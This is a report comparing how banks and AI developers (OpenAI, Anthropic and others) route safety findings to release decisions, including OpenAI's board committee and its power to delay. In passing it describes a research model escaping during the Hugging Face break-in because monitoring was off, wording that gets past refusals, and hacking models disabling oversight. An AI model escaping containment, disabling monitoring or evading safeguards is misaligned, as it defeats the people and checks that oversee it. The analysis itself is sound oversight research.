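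The final version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, covers 1995 to 2010. Its main outcome is tail risk, a measure of how badly a bank's shares did on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. The abstract gives the direction of these associations but not their size.

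The one-year lag helps a little in establishing cause, because a bank's calm year cannot have produced the previous year's score. In the 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes constant differences between banks, such as a traditionally cautious culture. Neither method deals well with a change of attitude. A board that grew nervous about property lending might promote its chief risk officer and cut the lending at the same time. The index would then rise and the risk would fall, even if the officer never objected to a loan.

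Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that banks appoint risk managers for show and give them no real power. Their results are evidence against this for banks in general, but an individual bank could still do it. Their sample of bank holding companies did not include Lehman, which was an investment bank. If they had scored Lehman, its index might have stayed the same or even risen when a former chief financial officer replaced Antoncic, because he was also a senior executive.

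A cleaner test would use banks that did not choose their own arrangements. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made this possible by requiring larger banks to have a board risk committee. But a bank that considers the committee a nuisance can set one up without changing how it operates.

The study is at best indirect evidence about the power to stop a model, because none of the items in its index records whether a risk manager can refuse anything. High pay and a seat among the executives are closer to what the bank guidance calls stature, which an adviser can also have. If the association is causal, it may support advisory review, because it would mean well-placed risk managers reduce risk whether or not they can formally block a decision. It would be less encouraging for a company whose reviewers have a formal veto but junior status.

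### No public count of refusals

Figures on how often validators reject or restrict a model would be the obvious test of their power, but none appear to be public, for the United States or elsewhere. Banks do not publish their model inventories, and American examiners must keep what they see in a bank confidential.

The nearest public figures come from supervisors. In 2021 the European Central Bank finished reviewing the models that 65 large banks used to calculate how much capital they needed. Its inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies in about 200 on-site investigations. As a result, the measure of risk that determines those banks' capital rose by about 12%, or €275 billion. Presumably the banks' own validators had already examined most of these models, so they had either missed many faults or failed to get them fixed. Banks short of capital also tend to choose less strict models,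 so a validator who objects to one is opposing something the bank's managers badly want.

Even a published rejection rate would be hard to interpret. If a bank's validators rejected one model in a hundred, they might be timid, or developers might hold back weak models because they know the validators are strict. A high rate could mean tough reviewers or careless developers. JPMorgan's VaR model would have been counted as approved with conditions, which makes the review sound effective.

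Figures on what happened after approval would be more informative. They would show how many conditions were overdue, how many models kept running past the deadline, and how often a committee loosened a limit a validator had set. A count of overdue conditions would have drawn attention to JPMorgan's model while the traders were still building their position.

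## How AI developers turn a safety recommendation into a release decision

Like banks, AI developers rarely reveal how they decided on a particular model, but several publish the procedure for getting a test result to whoever makes the decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive hears from a committee and then decides alone, while at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide jointly.

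### What OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives

OpenAI set out its procedure in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The procedure applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability, unless an earlier safeguards report already deals with the risk. It therefore covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents that only staff will use, if they are a substantial advance on what exists. A change to an old model can also count, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone could then run the model without OpenAI's monitoring, so the earlier safeguards report would no longer apply.

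A covered model first goes through automated tests. The biological weapons tests check, among other things, whether the model can help someone solve laboratory problems. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the High or Critical level. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because better tools may appear after the release.

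Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends safeguards. If the scores are low, it can recommend taking no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", in which human experts attack the model, scientists run laboratory studies or outside evaluators do their own tests.

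A high score alone does not determine the group's decision, because the group considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. A cautious group could treat a borderline model as dangerous, and a group under pressure could explain away a bad result, much as JPMorgan's reviewers accepted a spreadsheet they had called error-prone. OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that, as a precaution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

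A model at the High level needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, and gives evidence of how well the safeguard works. It also estimates the remaining risk. In the earlier example of a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the tester's discovery belongs in this report. If the report claims that the model reliably refuses such requests and that monitoring will catch anyone who gets through, the tester's wording disproves the first claim. The two-day delay in detection weakens the second, since OpenAI expects monitoring to stop malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.

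The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One factor is the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival's model gives novices the same help with weaker refusals, the launch's supporters can argue that the new model adds little danger.

OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. In the example, this favours switching off detailed biology answers for most customers over postponing the whole launch. A chief executive can accept such advice more easily. But it requires the reviewers to consider the disruption a delay would cause before the chief executive has seen the problem, which may lead them to ask for less than the evidence warrants.

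### How OpenAI's chief executive decides

The group sends its recommendation, with reasons, to "OpenAI Leadership", which is OpenAI's term for one person, the chief executive or a designate. That person also accepts any remaining risk.

This arrangement weakens what looks like the framework's firmest rule, that OpenAI must not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. On its own, that rule would stop the launch in the example until the engineers had fixed the refusals. But the group only advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. A chief executive who thinks a novice would never find the wording can reject the group's finding, decide the safeguards are sufficient, and launch without admitting to any breach of the rule.

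The framework lets the chief executive designate anyone to make the release decision, and that choice could matter a good deal. A head of safety would be close to the reviewers and their evidence, while a head of product would have a launch date to meet.

Reviewers also depend on the decision-maker for their seats. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and appoints the chair, a role the company expects to rotate. Rotation brings in fresh views, but a member who opposes a launch may need the same leaders to renew their term within a year. The framework has no rule against dropping a member for objecting. Executives can also remove a persistent objector without formally overruling anyone, as Lehman's did with Madelyn Antoncic.

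The group makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI bases its thresholds on them. It can also decide when to request a deep dive into a model that may be nearing the Critical level, and it can settle doubtful cases about whether the framework applies. These powers give the group more authority over what OpenAI examines than over what OpenAI does with the findings. For example, the chief executive does not have to wait for a deep dive, which could take weeks.

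An employee who believes that OpenAI is violating the framework can report it under a separate policy on raising concerns. The company promises to investigate and to correct any violation it confirms. A member of the group who is outvoted or overruled by the chair cannot use this policy, because nobody has broken a rule. The framework also does not provide for a written dissent to be sent to the chief executive with the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision afterwards, and the board can reverse it.

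For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact them. It makes no similar commitment to publish the group's recommendation. It would have to disclose a rejected recommendation only if it considered the rejection part of the context that was decisive for the launch, so disclosure is largely its own choice.

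According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". This wording helps reviewers because their recommendation covers the whole question, not just a technical part of it. A chief executive who launches against their advice cannot easily claim that they looked only at a narrow issue.

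### What OpenAI's later documents change

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and described the new document as applying that framework to particular legal duties (OpenAI, 2026).

The Frontier Governance Framework gives a reviewer more grounds for concern than the older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. A reviewer who feared that a model would help someone poison one town's water could cite the newer definition, although the expected harm would fall well short of the older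 one.

It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. But OpenAI considers its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may often work better than testing a model beforehand. A reviewer who wanted to stop a launch over manipulation would therefore have few test results to show the chief executive.

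The Frontier Governance Framework says that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless further safeguards reduce the risk. The sentence does not say who determines that the risk is too high. For details of how OpenAI governs deployment, the document refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which again points to the chief executive. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, and from outside experts "as available and appropriate", help inform the written justification for accepting a risk. The document assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish.

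In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI assigns different protections to each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the company shifts its focus to misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale.

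Testing at the internal stage could help reviewers find a problem earlier, when fewer people have plans that depend on the model. ProSight recommends early involvement to banks for much the same reason. But the tests give reviewers more power only if a bad result can hold the model back against the chief executive's wishes. If the chief executive also decides what follows from these tests, as the 2025 appendix provides for releases, the reviewers gain only a second chance to persuade the chief executive.

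The appendix may change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributed the rewrite to the break-in at Hugging Face and to a finding that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

The break-in exposed a weakness at the start of the review process. OpenAI had a new monitoring system that checked every token, or fragment of text, that a model processed, and was designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It added about 20% to the computing needed. The system was not running on the model that escaped because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Reviewers face the same difficulty. Somebody has to suspect that a model is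 dangerous before anyone writes a report about it, and without that report even a binding veto would not help them.

OpenAI kept using the old framework while it worked on the new one. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still developing a framework for the safety documents it wanted to require during training. The 2025 appendix is therefore the best public guide to who decides at OpenAI, but the rewritten version could change who does.

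### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The Safety Advisory Group relies on reports that other people write, so its advice depends on the quality of those reports. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team was responsible for assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain those risks.

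In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, published by the news site The Next Web the same month, Constantin (2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people in charge of biological risk and of hacking. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale, but the change came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

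OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

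OpenAI and the *Financial Times* both describe an arrangement in which different senior people look after different risks. They disagree mainly about what to call it. OpenAI counts these people as one team because they share a boss, while the *Financial Times* considers the team to have ended when its work moved into other teams. An outsider can't really settle the question without knowing how the staff worked together before July and afterwards.

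The answer could still affect releases. Constantin worried that no single team now saw all the risks, and some risks do span several subjects. In an example from the Preparedness Framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might disable the safeguards and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. Specialists in biology might trust those safeguards without knowing that a colleague had found a way around them. Jain is well placed to connect such findings if she has the time and staff.

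The formal decision chain did not change, because the Preparedness Framework gives the preparedness team no power over a release. The status of the Head of Preparedness is unclear. In May, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework listed a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who could propose amendments to it, but the spokesperson's statement, as Constantin quoted it, mentioned a head of safety and no head of preparedness.

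### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's governing text is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December.

Much of the process centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all models publicly available on a given date and some that only staff use. OpenAI's group reviews each covered deployment separately. A periodic report makes it easier to see how risks from several models add up, but it may appear months after a model's launch, so it cannot be the only check before launch.

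Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and the feedback go for final approval to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

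Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The post dates from the policy's first version in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The officer approves relevant decisions on developing or deploying models, checks that major contracts fit the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear and receives reports of violations.

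On paper, this position is stronger than any at OpenAI because the officer approves decisions rather than only advising on them. If the officer in the biological weapons example refused to approve Monday's launch, no clause would let either the officer or the chief executive decide alone.

But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both must agree, the officer can hold up a launch indefinitely, which is close to a veto. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, as chief executives usually can with their staff, the officer is only a senior adviser. The plain wording favours the first reading, since "the CEO and RSO" make the determination together. Yet the governance section doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them. A chief executive who can replace the officer could get the required agreement from a successor.

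In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, took over as its Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder and then chief technology officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Both probably had enough influence, since a co-founder is much harder to ignore than a risk manager three levels down. Bank regulators would probably be more concerned about objectivity. A chief science officer has a large part in building the models, and the regulators' SR 11-7 guidance expected someone independent of developers and users to at least review the validation critically. An officer from outside research might be more objective but easier to overrule.

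### Launches between Anthropic's reports

A company that releases models every few months will often launch one between two Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of such a model if it is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks the company has already analysed in public. If only staff use the model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from the automation of research or from high-stakes misalignment, where a model pursues harmful aims of its own in sensitive work. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before any analysis appeared.

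The next Risk Report must review past decisions to let staff use such models, explaining how the company made each one and whether it still appears reasonable given what people have learned since. Few of the bank documents require a similar review. JPMorgan's approval of its VaR model might have looked different in April if someone had had to defend it again.

Anthropic also has some form of review before a model reaches its staff, which its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers in a short section. Another section contains a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. This review may well catch errors that tired staff miss, but it can hardly count as independent, because the report assesses whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

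The decision the two officials make has also changed. Under the first version of the policy, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. A reviewer could object by showing that a required safeguard was missing. Under the current version, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It keeps its stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them if other developers do not. A reviewer who objects now has to argue that the benefits do not justify the risks, which is harder to show with a test result.

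For models that can help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as a package it calls ASL-3. The package includes classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways past them. If the new model came with weaker classifiers than the old one, the tester could show that the company was departing from its plan. If the classifiers were as strong as before but the new wording still defeated them, a departure would be much less clear, because Anthropic gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. The tester would then have to convince the chief executive and the officer that the danger outweighs the benefits of launching on Monday.

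Anthropic's leaders can always be more cautious than the policy requires. In April 2026 the company amended the text to clarify that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Like OpenAI's pauses, this was the leadership's own choice, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the Responsible Scaling Officer wanted a pause and the chief executive did not.

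### How Anthropic's staff can object

Apart from the officer, nobody on Anthropic's staff has a formal right to delay a release by objecting to it, though employees have several ways to make an objection known.

Internal feedback on a Risk Report is the most direct route for a tester's criticism to reach the board. The feedback goes to the board and the trust as well as to the chief executive and the officer, who make the decision, so directors could see a sharp criticism even if the chief executive dismissed it. The policy does not require the chief executive or the officer to answer the criticism. It also does not say whether the feedback is passed on in full or in summary, and a summary could soften the criticism considerably.

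Staff can also report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose among recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient sits on the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board on such reports every quarter. In March 2026 Anthropic published revised rules for these reports, which also let employees make informal inquiries about a possible breach.

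This procedure works better for reporting that the company bypassed the approval process than for reporting disagreement with a decision. A tester could report that the company had launched a model without the officer's approval, but a tester who believes that the chief executive and the officer followed every step and still made a terrible decision has no breach to report. By contrast, the bank guidance SR 11-7 let a validator escalate a finding simply because the model was poor.

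Many employees can at least see the evidence. The company shares its final Risk Reports unredacted with at least 200 of them, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. A chief executive could worry more about disagreement spreading among hundreds of informed colleagues, some of whom might resign and explain why, than about a committee's memo. This pressure is likely to come late, though, because the reports are shared widely only once they are final.

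Outside reviewers may also criticise a Risk Report. Anthropic must obtain at least one outside review if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment publicly. The chief executive and the officer have already approved the report by then, so for now public criticism can embarrass the company but is unlikely to come in time to change the decision. Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require that in future.

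About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in the policy, but not whether the decisions were right. This review is closer to a bank's internal audit than to its validation.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Four other developers described their decision chains more briefly in frameworks published in 2025. At Microsoft, staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. At Meta, a leadership team can request more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. As at OpenAI, executives at both companies receive advice that they may reject.

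Google DeepMind required a governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could become generally available. This requirement could work as a hold if independent reviewers sit on the body and Google's top executives cannot simply reverse its decisions. If the members are mostly executives with products to launch, the body is closer to Meta's leadership team. xAI relied more on individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, so it is less clear who would settle a dispute about a launch. Developers revise these frameworks often, so any of the four may have changed its rules since.

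### The five questions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are detailed enough to compare using the five questions about a reviewer's power.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What does the power cover? | Releases, some agents that only staff use, and development at the Critical level, for three kinds of capability | Decisions on development and deployment, for catastrophic risks |
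| Who can trigger it? | The Safety Advisory Group, whose chair makes any final decision for it | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by withholding approval; other staff can only comment or report a breach |
| What happens if the reviewer says nothing? | The chief executive can decide without the group | Not stated |
| Who can lift the objection? | The chief executive or a designate | Not stated for a dispute between the chief executive and the officer |
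| What record is left? | The group's decision and reasoning, which staff can request in summary; published reasons for major deployments | The decision, the Risk Report and internal feedback, all sent to the board and the trust; a redacted public report |

OpenAI's policy is clearer than Anthropic's, but it gives the safety reviewer little power. Anthropic's policy has two gaps, and the officer's power currently depends on an untested reading of the word "and". Anthropic could close both gaps by stating that a release requires the officer's prior written approval and that only the board can overturn a refusal.

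## Board committees with stated power to delay a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can stop a launch even if OpenAI's chief executive rejects the advice of the company's internal safety reviewers. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. No other leading developer appears to have published such an explicit power to halt a release. The committee was only advisory when it began in 2024, and most of what outsiders know about its use of this power comes from one witness in a lawsuit.

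### From advice to a power to delay

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. The committee's first task was to review the company's safety and security processes over 90 days and recommend changes to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review processes he was responsible for, and the committee could not enforce its recommendations.

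The board reviewed the recommendations, and OpenAI adopted them that September. One recommendation, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), was to make the committee more independent. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

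OpenAI's leaders were to brief the new committee on safety tests for major releases and send it regular reports on how models behaved afterwards. The committee, "along with the full board", would also oversee launches and have the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. OpenAI also planned to write clear success criteria for launches, which the committee would have to approve.

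The phrase "along with the full board" can mean that the committee and the board each have the authority to delay a release, or that the committee needs the board's agreement to do so. In the earlier example of a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, three of the committee's four members might be enough to stop Monday's launch if the committee can act alone. Otherwise, they must also persuade the board, which includes Altman.

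OpenAI later described the power without the qualifying phrase, writing in an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved" (OpenAI, 2025). The nonprofit's board had set out the committee's authority in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024. The resolution might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

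### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

The committee became more important when OpenAI reorganised its business to raise money more easily. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and pressed it to change the plan. OpenAI instead left the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

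The attorneys general of California and Delaware both set conditions before they agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. OpenAI accepted California's conditions in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware announced very similar conditions the next day in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

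Paragraph 11 of the California memorandum sets out the committee's main power. Under it, the committee keeps its existing authority to make the company reduce a model's risks, if necessary by stopping the release altogether. It can do this even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

This last provision helps the committee most, because the committee could stop a launch even if the chief executive argued that the model met every test in OpenAI's safety framework. It could also act on a danger that the framework does not track. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effect of chatbots on people's mental health (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*).

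Under the new structure, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, but the for-profit company builds and releases the models. In paragraph 9, the two organisations therefore agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

An approval right can be stronger than a power to halt, because the launch has to wait until the committee answers. But "effective" could mean something less than formal approval, and outsiders cannot easily judge "current practice". California was to receive a copy of the contract, but the public has not seen it.

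It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. Paragraph 9 gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", which suggests that it can intervene before release. However, the strongest measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release, which would not have stopped the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Paragraph 8 limits the arguments that the company's directors can use against the committee. On safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director could not properly oppose a ten-day delay on the grounds that a competitor is about to launch and will take customers. The director could still argue that humanity would be worse off if a more careless competitor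 took the lead, and in practice this might support the same decision.

### A hold that the nonprofit's board may be able to lift

The committee's power is closer to a hold than to a binding veto. The nonprofit's board created the power by resolution, and the memorandum does not prevent the board from changing it. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority but does not need the state's consent.

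The notice could also be short, because paragraph 11 sets no minimum period. For some other changes, including a change to the company's mission or the sale of control, the nonprofit must notify California at least 21 days before it consents. In principle, the board could tell the attorney general on a Friday that it was narrowing the committee's powers and narrow them the following Monday, although that would probably attract a lot of attention.

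The memorandum also does not specify whether the full board can lift a particular halt without changing the committee's general authority. If it can, the board's independence matters as much as the committee's. Altman and most of the company's other directors sit on that board.

### Kolter's testimony about two delays

When O'Brien interviewed him in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. He said its proceedings were confidential. He also said the agreements with the two states largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

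Kolter said more under oath six months later, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The fullest public account of this part of Kolter's evidence is in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who criticise the restructuring.

In the quoted transcript, Kolter said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that in many other cases, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

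This is the best evidence so far that a board committee at a frontier developer has held up releases, but it is thin. In the evidence that Not For Private Gain reported, Kolter did not name the models or give the dates, reasons or length of the delays. The requests could have concerned a flagship model with dangerous skills in biology or a minor product with a privacy flaw. They may have come before or after the October 2025 agreements.

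The memorandum lets the committee "require" measures, but Kolter said that it "requested" delays, and he had also spoken of a power to "request delays" in the interview with O'Brien. He may have been describing an order politely, or he may have meant a request that the company was free to refuse. The company apparently agreed both times, so the outcomes don't show which he meant.

The absence of pushback is equally hard to interpret. Executives may have complied because they knew the committee could force them to, because they agreed with its concerns, or because the delays mattered little to them. A dispute would have been more informative, especially one over a model the company badly wanted to release. If the committee had insisted and the model had stayed unreleased, outsiders would know that the committee could block a release.

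The informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's everyday influence than the formal requests. They suggest that OpenAI usually waits for the committee's final review before it releases a model, so a member can slow a launch by asking a question that takes a week to answer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have this advantage, because the chief executive can decide without it. Waiting for the committee might only be a habit, though, which OpenAI could drop more easily than a contractual obligation if it were in a hurry.

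### What critics say the committee lacks

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* welcomed the committee's new contractual rights as part of a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff, but warned that the commitments might turn out to be only words on paper.

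Calvin was among the signers of the campaign's September 2026 report. They checked OpenAI's conduct against the agreements, clause by clause, and rated the company "compliant" on the power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony. They called it encouraging that the committee had been able to act, but complained that it might be unable to use its power well.

They found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to helping the committee oversee the company, though it had hired people to give away money and run its general operations. The committee's members are part-time directors with other jobs, and they have to judge models that a large technical staff has spent months building and testing. Without staff of their own, they depend heavily on what the company's leaders choose to tell them. JPMorgan's model reviewers worked on models full time and still missed the mistake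 in the spreadsheet.

The California memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for ten engineers to repeat the biological weapons tests, and the company could not refuse if the nonprofit's board supported the request. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever made such a request.

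The critics' other main objection is about the same board. When they wrote, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, so the others were supposed to supervise a company they helped to run. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July. Each runs a business that is an OpenAI customer, which the critics thought might create a conflict of interest.

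*OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, published a year after the agreements, raised a similar concern about D'Angelo, one of the committee's original independent members. It reported that he held personal equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. A bank would normally want a reviewer to have no financial interest in the growth of the business under review, though an investment like this doesn't show that D'Angelo has ever been too lenient in reviewing a model.

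Not For Private Gain also wanted OpenAI to publish the contract that contains the approval right. Without it, outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions that the committee can block. The critics asked whether the committee's rights would survive if OpenAI sold shares to the public. They also pointed out that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the restructuring, does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment. Staff who follow the framework would learn only that the chief executive makes the decision.

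OpenAI maintains that the structure works as the states intended. Its *Built to benefit everyone* describes the foundation as controlling the business and keeping the mission at its centre. The company has also said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a slightly different impression during the Musk trial when he testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the nonprofit as an overseer. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, and he may only have meant that the testing happens inside the company. If so, the committee could still check that work, but its lack of known staff is more worrying.

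### The second director and the missing report

OpenAI had two obligations due around October 2026. It met the one concerning the nonprofit's board on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He also joined the committee, but no other OpenAI board.

The two states worded this requirement differently. Delaware required at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not serve on the company's board. Christiano clearly satisfies that. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair (NFP means the nonprofit). Read strictly, this could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025 and would give up a seat on the company's board. Christiano was not a director then. *OpenAI Report Card* still treated his appointment as meeting the requirement, but criticized OpenAI for doing the bare minimum. Two of the nonprofit's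 eleven directors now do not serve on the company's board.

Christiano adds to the committee's technical knowledge. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and later founded a research centre that studied how to tell whether a model could threaten its makers.

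In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to make the risk acceptable, but he wrote that developers could improve matters on their own, if necessary by slowing down.

Christiano's views might make him more willing to halt a release, but he cannot do so alone unless the committee's rules let a single member act. If the three other members from 2024 are still there, he and Kolter are two of five and would need the vote of at least one person who also sits on the company's board. Christiano asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, but the committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can currently verify very little about its behaviour or results.

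Soon after the appointment, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, described the committee as having the final say on releases, including that of OpenAI's Astra model the week before. Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them. If the committee did approve Astra, its reasons would be particularly useful to know, because OpenAI had given the model its highest danger rating for hacking.

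The company's other obligation, under paragraph 17 of the memorandum, is to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon after September, because OpenAI had completed its restructuring in late October 2025. In early December 2026, no report appeared to be public. The clause does not give a date, so OpenAI may be late, or it may believe it has until the end of the calendar year.

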